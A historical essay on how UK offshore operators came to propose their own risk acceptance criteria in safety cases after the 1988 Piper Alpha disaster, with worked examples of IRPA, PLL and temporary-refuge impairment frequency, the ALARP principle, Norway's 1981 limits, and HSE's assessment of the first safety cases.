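# Operator-proposed risk acceptance criteria in offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

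## Safety cases and the numbers in them

A risk acceptance criterion is a stated limit against which engineers judge a calculated risk. If the risk exceeds the limit, the company responsible has to reduce it. Since the early 1990s, the companies that run Britain's offshore oil and gas installations have proposed most of these limits themselves, in safety cases. A safety case is a document in which a company argues that it has identified its major hazards and has them under control. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's offshore safety regulator since 1991, must accept the safety case before the installation may operate. Since 2023, some developers of artificial intelligence have also set limits for themselves, in documents called frontier safety frameworks.

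The British arrangement came out of a single accident on Piper Alpha, a production platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. On the evening of 6 July 1988 one of its pumps tripped, and the night shift apparently started the standby pump, not knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its pressure relief valve and left a loosely fitted cover in its place. As little as 30 kg of condensate, mostly propane, leaked out and exploded at about 22.00. Over the next eighty minutes the fires burst three high-pressure gas pipelines. Macleod and Richardson's *Piper Alpha* (2018) describes how black smoke covered the helideck within about a minute and the crew never managed to launch a lifeboat. The accident killed 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers, 167 in all. Smoke killed 109 of them. Most died in the accommodation block, where they had gathered to wait, and at least 81 men were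 still inside when it slid into the sea.

In *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*, Pape (1992), who headed safety analysis in HSE's offshore division, wrote that many of the men might have lived if they had known how long that block would protect them and had had protected routes out of it. This is the reason for the temporary refuge (TR), a protected place where people gather in an emergency and decide whether to leave. The two numbers that matter most in what follows are the chance that this refuge fails and the chance that a given worker dies.

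Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990 and proposed two linked changes. Goal-setting regulation, which states the required result and leaves the means to the company, would replace detailed prescriptive rules, and each operator would have to make its own written case for safety. Goal-setting law leads almost automatically to self-set limits because, as Pape pointed out, a company that has only a broad goal to meet must work out more detailed criteria of its own before it can design anything.

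### What a safety case contains

The company legally responsible for the case is the duty holder. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), that means the operator of a production platform or the owner of an installation that does not produce, such as a mobile drilling rig. The duty holder must show four things:

- that its management system will keep it within the law and keep its contractors in order;
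- that it has proper arrangements for auditing that system;
- that it has identified every hazard capable of causing a major accident;
- that it has assessed how likely and how severe those accidents are, and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them.

The case must also describe the installation itself. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, the first of the series, required a description of the arrangements for protecting people from fire, smoke and fumes while they had to stay aboard. These arrangements, which the men on Piper Alpha largely lacked, included the refuge, the routes to it, the routes from it to the evacuation points, and the facilities inside it for monitoring the incident and organising an evacuation.

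Under the 2015 Regulations, the operator of a new platform must submit the safety case at least six months before operation begins, and the owner of a rig must submit it at least three months before moving the rig into place. After acceptance, the duty holder must follow the procedures in the case and review all of it at least every five years. The authority must also accept any significant changes. It can direct a duty holder to revise the case and can suspend the case if the revisions are inadequate. The installation must then stop operating.

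None of this law sets a figure for how much risk is too much. The figures in safety cases come from quantitative risk assessment (QRA), which calculates risk from the frequencies and consequences of possible accidents. An analyst lists the ways in which oil or gas could escape, takes a frequency for each from past leaks, models the resulting fire or explosion, and estimates who would be in its way and who would get out. For a long time, analysts largely decided for themselves how to do each step. Spouge (1999), in *A Guide To Quantitative Risk Assessment for Offshore Installations*, called the field "to a large extent a do-it-yourself activity" and noted that the British and Norwegian rules specified what an assessment must contain but not exactly how to carry it out. Individual operators and their consultants had most of the expertise.

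### What acceptance means

In the draft regulations that Pape quoted, HSE accepts a safety case when it notifies the sender that it is satisfied with the case made out in the document. The company remains responsible for the installation. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, states that HSE's staff assess the case as professionals and that their acceptance of it "does not mean that the installation is safe".

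Under that guidance, to "demonstrate" something in a safety case is to show it rather than prove it, so inspectors should normally accept information that is convincing on its face. They base acceptance on the document and any clarifications or amendments the duty holder makes during assessment, and the guidance states that "no verification is involved." In 1992 Pape had still expected that HSE would probably need to examine supporting references and perhaps send people offshore to look. The duty holder must separately engage an independent verifier to examine the equipment on which safety depends, such as pumps, valves and walls, but the verifier does not check the risk calculation or the limit.

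HSE can still refuse a case if the management system looks unlikely to keep the company within the law, if the audit arrangements look unlikely to work, or if the hazard assessment is so weak that decisions based on it are probably invalid. The most far-reaching ground for refusal is that further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable. An inspector who finds such a measure has a reason to reject a case even if every number in it falls within the company's limits.

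HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator now accept safety cases jointly, as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. HSE says it has not changed how it regulates the industry since Britain left the European Union.

### Three numbers on an invented platform

Three measures recur throughout the offshore record, and it is easy to mix them up.

- **Individual risk per annum (IRPA)** is the yearly probability that a given worker dies, counting the time for which that worker is exposed.
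- **Potential loss of life (PLL)** is the expected number of deaths per year on the installation.
- **TR impairment frequency (TRIF)** is how often per year the refuge is expected to become unsurvivable before people have had time to muster, decide and leave.

A hypothetical platform has 100 people on board at any moment. Each worker spends half the year offshore, so the platform employs 200 people. Its only possible major accident is a large gas fire, which the analyst expects once every 500 years. In nine out of ten fires, the refuge protects the people inside and one person working near the leak dies. In the tenth, the refuge fills with smoke and 41 people die. Ten fires would therefore kill 50 people, an average of five per fire, so anyone on board when a fire starts has a 5% chance of dying in it.

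For the individual worker, the analyst multiplies the accident frequency by the chance of death and by the share of the year spent offshore:

$$\text{IRPA} = \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{5}{100} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

For the platform as a whole, the number of people on board takes the place of the worker's share of the year:

$$\text{PLL} = \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{5}{100} \times 100 = \frac{1}{100}$$

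That is one death per century on average. (The two results agree, since 200 workers at 1 in 20,000 each also make 1 in 100.) The refuge calculation leaves people out altogether and needs only the frequency of the fire and the chance that the refuge fails in it:

$$\text{TRIF} = \frac{1}{500} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

Now let the company change its staffing and nothing else.

| | On board | Employed | Share of year offshore | IRPA | PLL | TRIF |
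|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 100 | 200 | 1/2 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Half the crew | 50 | 100 | 1/2 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.005 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Same crew size, half the time offshore | 100 | 400 | 1/4 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 |

Halving the crew halves PLL because half as many people are exposed, but the risk to each remaining worker stays the same. The table does not account for the possibility that a smaller crew might muster faster or spend more of its time beside the compressors. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, described individual risk as largely independent of the number of people exposed, and warned that PLL often favours whichever design has the fewest people on it. PLL also hides the size of accidents. On the invented platform, the figure of 0.01 does not show that most of the expected deaths come from one rare fire that kills 41 people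 at once.

The last row of the table shows that IRPA can also be misleading. Halving the time each worker spends offshore halves the figure without making the platform safer, because the company has spread the same expected deaths over more people. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, issued in 2006, calls for care where a risk looks low only because people are seldom there, and prefers to count risk per year of occupation in such cases. It also calls for duty holders to consider people whose risk is well above the average. If an operator who works next to the gas plant has a 20% chance of dying in the fire, his IRPA from the fire is 1 in 5,000, four times the figure in the table. A real IRPA also includes every other source of danger, such as falls, dropped loads and helicopter flights. If those contribute another 1 in 10,000 on the invented platform, the average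 worker's total is 1.5 in 10,000.

TRIF describes the refuge, not a person, so it should not account for time spent on board. Some duty holders or their consultants include that time anyway. HSE's *Temporary Refuge Impairment Frequency (TRIF) for Normally Unattended Installations (NUI)*, which covers small platforms that crews only visit, describes analysts multiplying the yearly frequency by the fraction of time the platform was occupied and still labelling the result "per year". If a crew is aboard one day in ten, a refuge that fails once in 500 years would appear in the safety case as one that fails once in 5,000. HSE treats about 1 in 1,000 per year as the threshold of intolerability, so this adjustment can make a refuge that exceeds the threshold appear to be well below it.

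The TRIF also depends on what counts as failure of the refuge. For Pape in 1992, the refuge failed when conditions inside became "inimical to life" too soon. By 2006 HSE counted any loss of the refuge's ability to do its job, including collapse of the supporting structure and loss of command or communications. For the same platform, an analyst who counts loss of communications as a failure will get a higher TRIF than one who counts only smoke and heat, so two companies that both quote 1 in 1,000 have not necessarily set the same limit.

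### The three bands, and why passing is not enough

The usual framework for judging such numbers divides risk into three bands. Risk above an upper limit is intolerable, and cost might not be accepted as a reason for failing to reduce it. Risk below a much lower limit is broadly acceptable. Risk between the two limits is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the duty holder must keep reducing it until the cost of further reductions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

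For workers, the upper limit is an IRPA of 1 in 1,000 and the lower limit is 1 in a million. HSE first chose the upper figure because it roughly matched the risk in the most dangerous trades. Lewis found that both limits are generally used internationally and that real facilities nearly always fall between them. The invented platform does too, at 1.5 in 10,000. For TRIF, HSE supplied the first British benchmark, 1 in 1,000 per year, as a starting point. Otherwise, according to Pape, HSE expected each company to propose its own criteria and did not intend to write any.

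A company whose risk is below the upper limit may still have to reduce it further. Lewis called it a common misconception that meeting the limit is enough. Suppose the owner of the invented platform could fit better smoke dampers for £400,000, so that the refuge fails in one fire out of twenty instead of one out of ten. The average fire would then kill three people instead of five. At one fire every 500 years, over the 25 years the platform has left, this saves a tenth of a life, so the dampers cost £4 million per life saved. In 2006 HSE valued a life at £1 million for this purpose, and expected an offshore company to be ready to spend at least six times that sum before calling a cost grossly disproportionate. The dampers cost less than £6 million per life saved, so the company should fit them, even though its IRPA was already far below the limit.

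If the same platform had half the crew, the dampers would save half as many lives for the same money. The cost per life saved would rise to £8 million and the dampers would no longer be required on cost-benefit grounds, although each worker would gain the same safety benefit. For this sort of reason, HSE wanted such calculations used cautiously, in support of engineering judgement and established good practice, and wrote that in reality there is no simple cut-off. Lewis thought no further measures were necessary in the lowest risk band, but HSE expected duty holders to consider even there whether they could reasonably do more.

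In theory, then, the upper limit only rules out risks too high for any argument to justify, and the ALARP duty is supposed to ensure that risks below it are reduced further where that is worthwhile. In practice, it is much easier to check that a risk is below the limit than that no further reduction is worth making, so a company whose figure is well below the limit has an obvious temptation to stop there.

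### Convergence, challenge and drift

Whether it was wise to let companies propose their own limits depends on what they and HSE then did. One question is whether companies that were free to choose different limits chose similar ones, and at what level. Pape thought in 1992 that the first round of safety cases might point to a general consensus. Agreement would not by itself show that the limits were good, since companies can copy each other or the regulator's first benchmark without asking whether they could do better.

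A regulator that declines to set a numerical risk criterion is in an awkward position when it objects to an operator's. HSE had the power to refuse a safety case or demand changes to it. It matters whether HSE used that power to challenge weak criteria and convenient calculations, or mostly checked that the case had the right chapters.

Drift here means any of three changes by which a limit that once constrained a company gradually stops doing so. The invented platform can undergo all three. Suppose its owner originally promised a TRIF of no more than 1 in 10,000. The calculated figure is 1 in 5,000, so the platform does not meet the limit.

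- **The company loosens the limit.** It adopts 1 in 1,000 instead, and the platform passes.
- **The company alters the calculation so that the same plant passes.** A new smoke model has the refuge failing in one fire out of 25 instead of one out of ten. TRIF drops to 1 in 12,500 and nobody has touched the platform.
- **The plant departs from what the case assumed.** The smoke dampers rust until the refuge would really fail in one fire out of four. The true figure is now 1 in 2,000, while the safety case still shows 1 in 5,000.

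A loosened limit is the easiest of these to catch, because anyone with both editions of the safety case can compare them. An altered calculation is harder to judge, and an inspector has to know why the figure changed. The new smoke model may well be better, particularly as HSE had hoped that analysts would err on the side of pessimism where they were unsure, and removing surplus pessimism is legitimate. The document doesn't show whether dampers have rusted, and since acceptance involves no verification, somebody has to go out to the platform and look at them.

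## From Norway's first limits to Britain's first benchmark, 1981 to 1993

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which coordinated safety control of fixed platforms in Norway's waters, issued guidelines on 1 September 1981 for judging platforms at the design stage. The guidelines put a yearly limit on how often a platform could lose its shelter, nearly seven years before Piper Alpha. The National Bureau of Standards' *Application of Risk Analysis to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations* (1985), the proceedings of an American workshop, includes an unofficial translation of the guidelines and an explanation by Øystein Berg, the directorate's deputy director.

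### Norway's limit for platforms on paper

A company that wanted to develop a Norwegian field had to submit a general plan, and the authorities had to accept it before detailed engineering could begin. The directorate required this plan to include a safety evaluation of the platform concept. At that stage the company could still move the living quarters by changing the drawings.

The company had to design the platform so that an accident would not endanger anyone outside its immediate vicinity. The directorate was satisfied on this point if three things kept working:

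- at least one escape way from central positions, normally for at least an hour;
- the shelter areas, until people could evacuate safely;
- the main support structure, for a specified time that depended on the platform and its location.

The company could not normally count on outside help, such as fire-fighting ships, for the first four hours.

No platform can withstand every conceivable accident, so the directorate let companies exclude the most improbable ones from the design. The platform had to survive the rest, which the directorate called "design accidental events". Analysts called the excluded accidents "residual events". Under the limit, for each type of accident, the residual events that would disable any one main function could have a total probability of no more than about 1 in 10,000 per year.

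Suppose an analyst expects a small process fire once in 50 years, a medium one once in 500, a large one once in 5,000 and an enormous one once in 20,000. The designer may leave out the enormous fire, since its frequency is half the limit of one in 10,000 a year. Leaving out the large fire as well would bring the total to 2.5 in 10,000, which is too much. The shelter therefore has to survive the large fire, through either enough distance or a strong enough wall. The scheme is clever because it turns a probability into a particular fire that an engineer can design against.

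The total risk allowed depended on whether the limit applied to each type of accident or to all of them together. The directorate listed nine types, counting combinations and a catch-all category, so a platform that used its whole allowance for every type could lose its shelter about 9 times in 10,000 years. In the same proceedings, the risk analysts David Slater and R. A. Cox put the limit on all residual events together at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, "depending on the interpretation". Cox (1990), in *The Application of Risk Assessment to Existing Installations*, settled on roughly 1 in 1,000, which fits a limit of 1 in 10,000 for each type. Norwegian rules on structural strength also use the 1 in 10,000 figure. Moan (2009), in *Development of accidental collapse limit state criteria for offshore structures*, dates the first quantitative version of those rules to 1984 and says a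 platform must survive the damage from accidental loads with a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000.

The directorate described the number as a magnitude to aim for, because there was often too little data for a detailed calculation. It normally accepted an engineering judgement based on experience and available records. If it thought a company had chosen unreasonably mild fires or explosions to design against, it could demand a justification.

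The guidelines did not require a calculation of the risk that remained. But once analysts had listed the accidents that would destroy a shelter, they only had to add up the frequencies of those accidents to get an impairment frequency. Berg's paper reproduces the table of contents of an evaluation for a new water-injection platform on the Ekofisk field. It lists a "summation" of residual event frequencies and an appendix on the impairment of the platform's main functions. The British TRIF is an impairment frequency for one function, the refuge.

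Cox thought the guidelines had a major effect on design, and compared two platforms as evidence. Statfjord A, built before the guidelines, was squarish and somewhat cluttered, with conventional lifeboats. Gullfaks A, built after them, was long, with the accommodation at a distance from the hazardous areas, straight escape ways on several levels, free-fall lifeboats and blast-resistant walls. Two platforms are a small sample, and Gullfaks A's designers also had several more years of North Sea accidents to learn from. But Aarstad, who worked in the directorate, also found the difference between platforms built before and after 1981 very clear (*The Norwegian Regulations Concerning Risk Assessment and Their Implications in Emergency Planning*, 1990).

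The evaluations could also correctly identify the main dangers. One of the first, for the Heimdal platform, found that process leaks, well blowouts and failures of pipeline risers (the pipes that connect a platform to the pipelines on the seabed) dominated the risk. Its analysts published the results in 1983, five years before a process leak started the fire on Piper Alpha and burst gas pipelines fed it.

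Aarstad also acknowledged that companies could fake a risk analysis or treat it as a mathematical game, and that some had ordered one only to satisfy the authorities, with no intention of using it to make decisions. A numerical limit does not prevent this and may encourage it, since a company that only wants approval needs only a calculated risk below the limit.

One way of passing was not open to Norwegian companies. Floyd Tuler, an American engineer who introduced the workshop's discussions, described the general procedure: compare the estimated risk with the acceptance criteria and, if it fails, revise the design or modify the criteria. A Norwegian company could revise its design, but the directorate held the criteria. A company that writes its own can do either. (Norway itself was about to move in that direction, with new rules that would require operators to define acceptance criteria.)

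### Britain's rules without a number

British offshore law in the 1980s had no comparable limit. After the exploration rig *Sea Gem* collapsed, Parliament passed the Mineral Workings (Offshore Installations) Act 1971, and regulations followed on subjects including construction and survey, operational safety and emergency procedures. Oil and Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) described the result as one rigid set of rules for every installation, which the authorities enforced by inspection. Such rules allow an inspector to check that a platform has the right equipment, but they don't require anyone to work out how long the accommodation would keep smoke out.

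Britain had already moved some way towards safety cases on land, where regulations of 1984 required the operators of major hazard sites to submit safety reports. These regulations did not apply offshore. Barrell, who ran HSE's Offshore Safety Division, gave this history in a 1992 conference paper in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*.

British operators used some risk analysis, mostly to answer isolated design questions. In one case, analysts studied the risks of a large gas pipeline and its riser, partly to decide whether a seabed valve was worth its cost. But according to Cox, nobody did a full risk analysis of a British platform before Piper Alpha, so few operators can have had a limit for refuge failure ready to propose when the inquiry began.

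### What Cullen recommended

Lord Cullen took evidence on QRA from industry experts, consultants and both the British and Norwegian regulators, and decided that it would be a valuable source of information for decisions about offshore safety. Pape listed Cullen's reasons. QRA was clearly practical offshore, where installations were more alike than hazardous sites on land. The risks were relatively high, many people both worked and lived on board, the accidents in question had actually happened, and platforms were substantial enough to justify the expense.

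Oil and Gas Journal (1990) reported that Cullen also found many of the existing rules unduly restrictive because they imposed solutions instead of objectives. He thought they became out of date as technology advanced, and he saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of wider safety considerations. For these reasons he favoured goal-setting law, and he wanted companies to be free to depart from any guidance issued under it.

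His report made 106 recommendations. In Barrell's account, recommendations 2 and 4 made demonstrating safe operation the central feature of the new system, and recommendations 8 and 9 required companies to get the regulator's acceptance of each safety case, not just submit it. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, later reminded the Commons that he had announced the government's acceptance of the whole report on 12 November 1990, the day he published it (Hansard, 1991).

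For most of the safety case, Cullen left open how and where to use QRA. The refuge was the exception. There he recommended "a demonstration by quantified risk assessment of major hazards" on two points:

- that "the acceptance standards have been met" for the risk to the refuge, the escape routes, the embarkation points and the lifeboats;
- that the company had taken all reasonably practicable steps to keep people safe in the refuge and on their way out of it.

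Cullen wanted both a limit and the ALARP duty, and a company could not excuse a refuge that failed the standard just by citing the cost of a better one.

The wording also resembles Norway's. Companies had to assess the risk from "design accidental events", the directorate's term from 1981. Taken literally, this is a little odd, because a platform should by definition survive a design accidental event. HSE later asked companies to count failures of the refuge both in accidents it was designed for, such as a fire in which a ventilation intake fails to close, and in more extreme ones.

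The recommendation does not specify who was to set "the acceptance standards". Barrell reported that Cullen wanted them to be tough because he expected them to be one of the main pressures for improvement.

Operators broadly welcomed the report, and those quoted in Oil and Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Assess Cullen Report's Fallout* (1990) hoped that responsibility would pass promptly from the Department of Energy to HSE. What would count as a refuge also had large financial consequences for them. According to Oil and Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*, British operators would have spent £750 million on safety between the accident and the end of 1990, and the heaviest future spending would go on bringing the accommodation on older platforms up to the required standard for refuge and evacuation.

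### The regulator supplies the first figure

HSE concluded that it would have to suggest the first acceptance criteria for the refuge, so the first British impairment number came from the regulator rather than operators. In Pape's account of the draft guidance, a refuge should generally fail within its stated endurance time less than once in 1,000 years, and that time should be at least one hour.

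HSE judged that people would usually need at least an hour to muster, assess the situation, decide whether to fight the accident, wait or leave, and prepare and carry out an evacuation. Each company had to show that an hour was enough on its own installation or choose a longer time. A company that wanted a shorter time would need a very stringent justification.

The limit on frequency has little effect without the limit on time. Suppose that on the invented platform, with its TRIF of 1 in 5,000, smoke from the fire takes 45 minutes to become deadly in the refuge. With an endurance time of one hour, that fire counts as a failure. If the company instead claimed that everyone could leave within half an hour, the fire would no longer count, and the TRIF would drop to zero.

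HSE also treated the refuge as a system that included the room where people muster, the routes into it from occupied parts of the platform, and the routes out of it to the helideck and lifeboats. Not all of the routes had to last the full hour. The routes in could fail sooner because people use them at the start. The routes out might be needed only briefly, but perhaps long after the accident began, and Pape suggested that smoke hoods could help people through them.

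Pape gave a reason for the hour but none for the 1 in 1,000. A rough calculation shows how demanding it was. If a refuge failure killed everyone on board, and each worker spent half the year offshore, a refuge exactly at the benchmark would contribute

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{2{,}000}$$

to each worker's IRPA. That is half of the 1 in 1,000 that HSE regarded as the most a worker should ever face, before counting helicopter flights, falls or deaths outside the refuge. Not every failure would kill everyone, so the real contribution would usually be smaller.

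At first glance the benchmark looks ten times looser than the Norwegian limit, but the two numbers measure different things.

| | Norway, 1981 | Britain, 1992 draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the figure | Norwegian Petroleum Directorate | HSE |
| Where it applied | New platform concepts | New and existing installations |
| What it limited | Loss of one main function through one type of accident | Failure of the refuge system, mainly through fire and explosion |
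| Yearly limit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Endurance | One hour for an escape way; until safe evacuation for shelter | At least one hour |

A hypothetical platform with a single hazard, whose refuge fails once in 5,000 years, would exceed the Norwegian limit by a factor of two but fall below the British limit by a factor of five. For a platform with many hazards, the two limits are much closer, because nine Norwegian allowances of 1 in 10,000 add up to nearly 1 in 1,000, the British limit. Britain was therefore much more lenient towards a platform with one dominant hazard, but perhaps hardly more lenient towards one whose risk was spread evenly across many.

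The British figure also had to work for existing platforms. Cox counted well over 100 major platforms in the British sector that might need assessment, and explained why a limit meant for new designs would fit them badly. Owners cannot rearrange an old platform, and new fire walls add weight and may block natural ventilation. The construction work is also dangerous, since it can involve extra helicopter flights and diving, and the platform may have only a few years left in which to benefit. Cox therefore proposed estimating how many deaths an improvement would prevent over the platform's remaining life, then subtracting the deaths expected from doing the work.

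This can change the answer. The smoke dampers for the invented platform cost £4 million per life saved when it had 25 years left. If the platform had only five years left, they would save a fiftieth of a life, and the cost per life saved would rise to £20 million. If fitting them carried a 1 in 200 chance of killing someone, that risk would cancel a quarter of the benefit. By Cox's method, an owner could reasonably leave a refuge on an old platform in a state that would be unacceptable on a new one.

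Pape accepted the principle, writing that ALARP permitted significant differences between installations where improvements were harder to make, while new designs should include state-of-the-art safety features. Two companies could therefore apply the same reasoning and end up with quite different refuges, which makes it harder to tell whether companies' criteria converged.

### What HSE left to the companies

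HSE let the companies set the figures for everything except the refuge. It expected each company to write a policy on how it would use QRA, including, where appropriate, its own basis for weighing costs against benefits. Not every hazard needed a full calculation. Pape thought a partial one, or a tried engineering standard, might sometimes be better, particularly where a laborious study would delay an urgent decision.

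Companies would eventually set their own refuge criteria as well. Pape said only that this would happen "in due course", and described HSE's figures as "initial benchmarks" that would help to set the scene. He also insisted that the purpose of QRA was not simply to satisfy a target imposed from outside. There is some tension between HSE's wish for operators to think for themselves about the refuge and its decision to begin by giving them a number to aim at.

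HSE also developed the three-band framework for individual risk. Cox reported in 1990 that the framework was generally accepted in principle, but its precise numbers were not. Companies were thus free to propose their own criteria, though the regulator had already published the most prominent candidates.

### The argument over minimum standards

The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, published the draft Regulations and guidance for consultation in February 1992. By the time the consultation closed on 1 May, HSE had received more than 100 responses from operators, contractors, trade unions, consultants and academics. Barrell described the industry's attitude as constructive, but several of the objections concerned fundamental parts of the scheme.

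Some respondents strongly supported the refuge concept. Others thought HSE had tied it too closely to big production platforms and had made the guidance too prescriptive and the acceptance standards too inflexible. Barrell conceded that Cullen's analysis mainly concerned large, complex, fixed platforms like Piper Alpha. HSE still had to work out how the idea should apply to mobile rigs, small installations with few people, and installations that crews only visit. Barrell promised that the duty holder would determine what refuge was appropriate, and that HSE would be responsive to a convincing case.

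Some in the industry wanted to go further and have no minimum acceptance standards, with everything negotiated case by case. Barrell refused. He argued that flexibility about the form of a refuge did not mean its performance should have no minimum standard, and that Cullen had wanted demanding standards because they would push companies to improve.

Barrell had the better of this argument, I think most readers would agree, at least for the first round of safety cases.

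Without a minimum standard, HSE would have had to argue about the refuge one installation at a time, with companies that knew their platforms far better than it did. Its Offshore Safety Division was also short of staff, with about 100 people in April 1991 and 226 a year later, 108 of them inspectors. It aimed for about 400 by April 1994. A published benchmark at least lets an inspector ask why a company has missed it.

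Case-by-case negotiation would also have let an operator who wanted a cheaper refuge argue for a shorter endurance time, a narrower definition of failure, or no refuge at all. The draft guidance restricted each of these options by setting the one-hour minimum, defining failure as deadly conditions arising before people had had time to leave, and allowing a company to omit part or all of the refuge only in special cases where its functions were clearly unnecessary.

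Mansfield, who looked at the proposals as a risk assessor, raised a different worry in *Proposed Offshore Safety Cases*. He saw that a numerical criterion could conflict with reasonable practicability, though he expected a solution that satisfied both in most cases. For example, an old platform's refuge might fail once in 800 years even after the owner had made every improvement that was not grossly expensive. The owner would have met the ALARP duty, but the refuge would miss the benchmark. HSE's wording left some room for such exceptions, since it expected refuges to meet the figure "in general".

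Respondents also complained that HSE put too much emphasis on QRA and too little on its limitations. The oil industry had held this view for years. At the 1984 workshop Struan Simpson of the E&P Forum, an international industry body, reported on a survey of 168 projects at 16 major companies. The companies valued risk analysis as a supplement to ordinary engineering, but he warned that the resulting probabilities had to be treated as subjective in most cases. Barrell agreed that nobody should use QRA mechanically or as a substitute for engineering judgement.

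Pape gave a sharper answer to doubts about the numbers by citing a book on risk analysis in oil prospecting. It suggested that the winning sealed bid for a concession is often double the next highest and may be 10 to 100 times the lowest. Oil companies evidently made large decisions on very uncertain estimates when money was at stake. This is a fair reply to anyone who wanted to discard QRA altogether, but it is less help in defending a fixed limit, because an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten cannot show whether a refuge fails once in 500 years or once in 5,000. Pape proposed that companies state their assumptions and uncertainties, so that HSE could judge how much a figure meant before comparing it with the benchmark.

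Barrell also had to defend formal acceptance, which the law did not require for sites on land. He argued that it would be inconsistent to demand that a company demonstrate its safety and then neither accept nor reject the demonstration. He also argued that offshore workers deserved the additional assurance because they were isolated and unusually exposed if an accident escalated. If a safety case fell short, HSE planned to discuss the deficiencies with the company and ask for a revised or additional submission during a transitional period.

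### What became law

The government made the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations in November 1992, and they came into force on 31 May 1993. They required companies to demonstrate much the same things about management, audit and major hazards as under the 2015 Regulations, and to reduce the risks to the lowest level reasonably practicable.

In the draft that Pape quoted, a major accident included major structural damage or loss of stability, a helicopter collision, the failure of life support for divers, and any fire, explosion or release of a dangerous substance that killed or seriously injured someone. It also included any other work accident that killed or seriously injured five or more people, such as a crane dropping its load on a group of workers.

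The company had to state the performance standards it had set for the "temporary refuge", which Cullen had called a "temporary safe refuge", and the minimum time it intended the protection to last. It also had to use QRA to demonstrate that its arrangements reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

Some observers outside the industry remained uneasy. Five weeks after the Regulations came into force, a Glasgow University professor marked the anniversary of the disaster in *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, published in The Independent. In *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, Smallman (1994) called the Regulations a major step in the right direction but found problems with objective-based rules, QRA, and the concepts of ALARP and acceptance.

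HSE put the 1 in 1,000 figure and the one-hour minimum in its guidance, not in the Regulations. Pape had stressed that such guidance was not mandatory and should not stop companies from using reasonably practicable alternatives. Barrell had kept his minimum standard, but a company could legally propose another if it made a good enough case.

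## What HSE found in the first safety cases, 1993 to 1995

Companies had six months from 31 May 1993 to send HSE a safety case for every installation already working in British waters, and all 216 cases arrived in time. HSE then had until 30 November 1995 to assess them, after which nobody could legally operate an installation without an accepted case. In Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, Barrell explained that the two years were for HSE to assess the cases, not a grace period for late companies.

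Safety cases were confidential, so outsiders could not compare the limits in them. The fullest public account of the first round is HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), published while the assessments were still going on. It combines two studies of HSE's assessment records with three surveys HSE commissioned from Aberdeen University. HSE was partly judging its own work, but it published enough of the underlying figures for readers to check some of the conclusions.

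### Two years to assess 216 cases

By 31 March 1995, eight months before the deadline, HSE had finished 92 of the 118 assessments it had planned to complete by then and had formally accepted 89 cases. Baily (1996), who had joined HSE's assessment team in 1993, reported in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations by the deadline and refused none. On these figures, HSE accepted about 136 cases in the last eight months, about one and a half times as many as it had accepted before then.

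In *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, Allison (1995), who had taken over HSE's Offshore Safety Division in July 1994, attributed the faster pace partly to simpler guidance and a simpler assessment process. He also credited an agreement that each operator would submit one "exemplar" case for HSE to assess first. HSE and the operator settled general questions on the exemplar, which then set the pattern for the operator's other cases. This was efficient, and it probably made each company's cases more alike. However, a weak assumption that got past HSE in the exemplar could also get through in the other cases.

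The deadline limited how closely HSE could examine each safety case. Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, who were HSE specialists, described the work in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (1995). Assessors checked whether the steps of each case fitted together logically, and tested the quality of the analysis only in selected areas, for instance where the risk was relatively high or the company had tried something new.

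### What HSE's objections changed

An assessor who found a problem normally discussed it with the company first. If that did not settle it, HSE sent an "issue note" ranked by severity. A level 1 note meant the company had to resolve the issue before HSE could accept the case, and a level 2 note meant the issue might prevent acceptance. Levels 3 and 4 were for enquiries and for confirming progress.

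By 31 March 1995 HSE had sent 13 level 1 notes and 575 level 2 notes, or nearly three for every case submitted. Companies had resolved all but one of the level 1 notes and all but 42 of the level 2 notes. The numbers had dropped since May 1994, but HSE had also changed how it used the notes, so the totals are a poor guide to how much pressure it was putting on companies at any given time.

HSE analysed the notes from a limited number of cases but did not say how many. About 45% of the notes concerned engineering, 40% hazard analysis and risk assessment, and 15% management systems. Only about 10% led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management. For another 45%, the company clarified its argument, and for the remaining 45%, it supplied more information.

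Nine out of ten notes led to changes in the paperwork but not on the platform. HSE argued in its defence that assessment also works indirectly, because a company that expects a competent reader will examine its own platform more carefully before submitting anything. HSE thought this effect might be at least as large as the direct one, but admitted that it was hard to measure.

*Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes an operator that reconsidered where its workers should live because it expected the regulations. The company built an extra support structure for a new accommodation module and linked it to the rest of the complex with a 70-metre bridge, choosing the length based on the predicted effects of a riser failure. Another company, while preparing its case, noticed that long stretches of pressure relief pipework on a 1970s platform had no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about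 £6 million fixing this.

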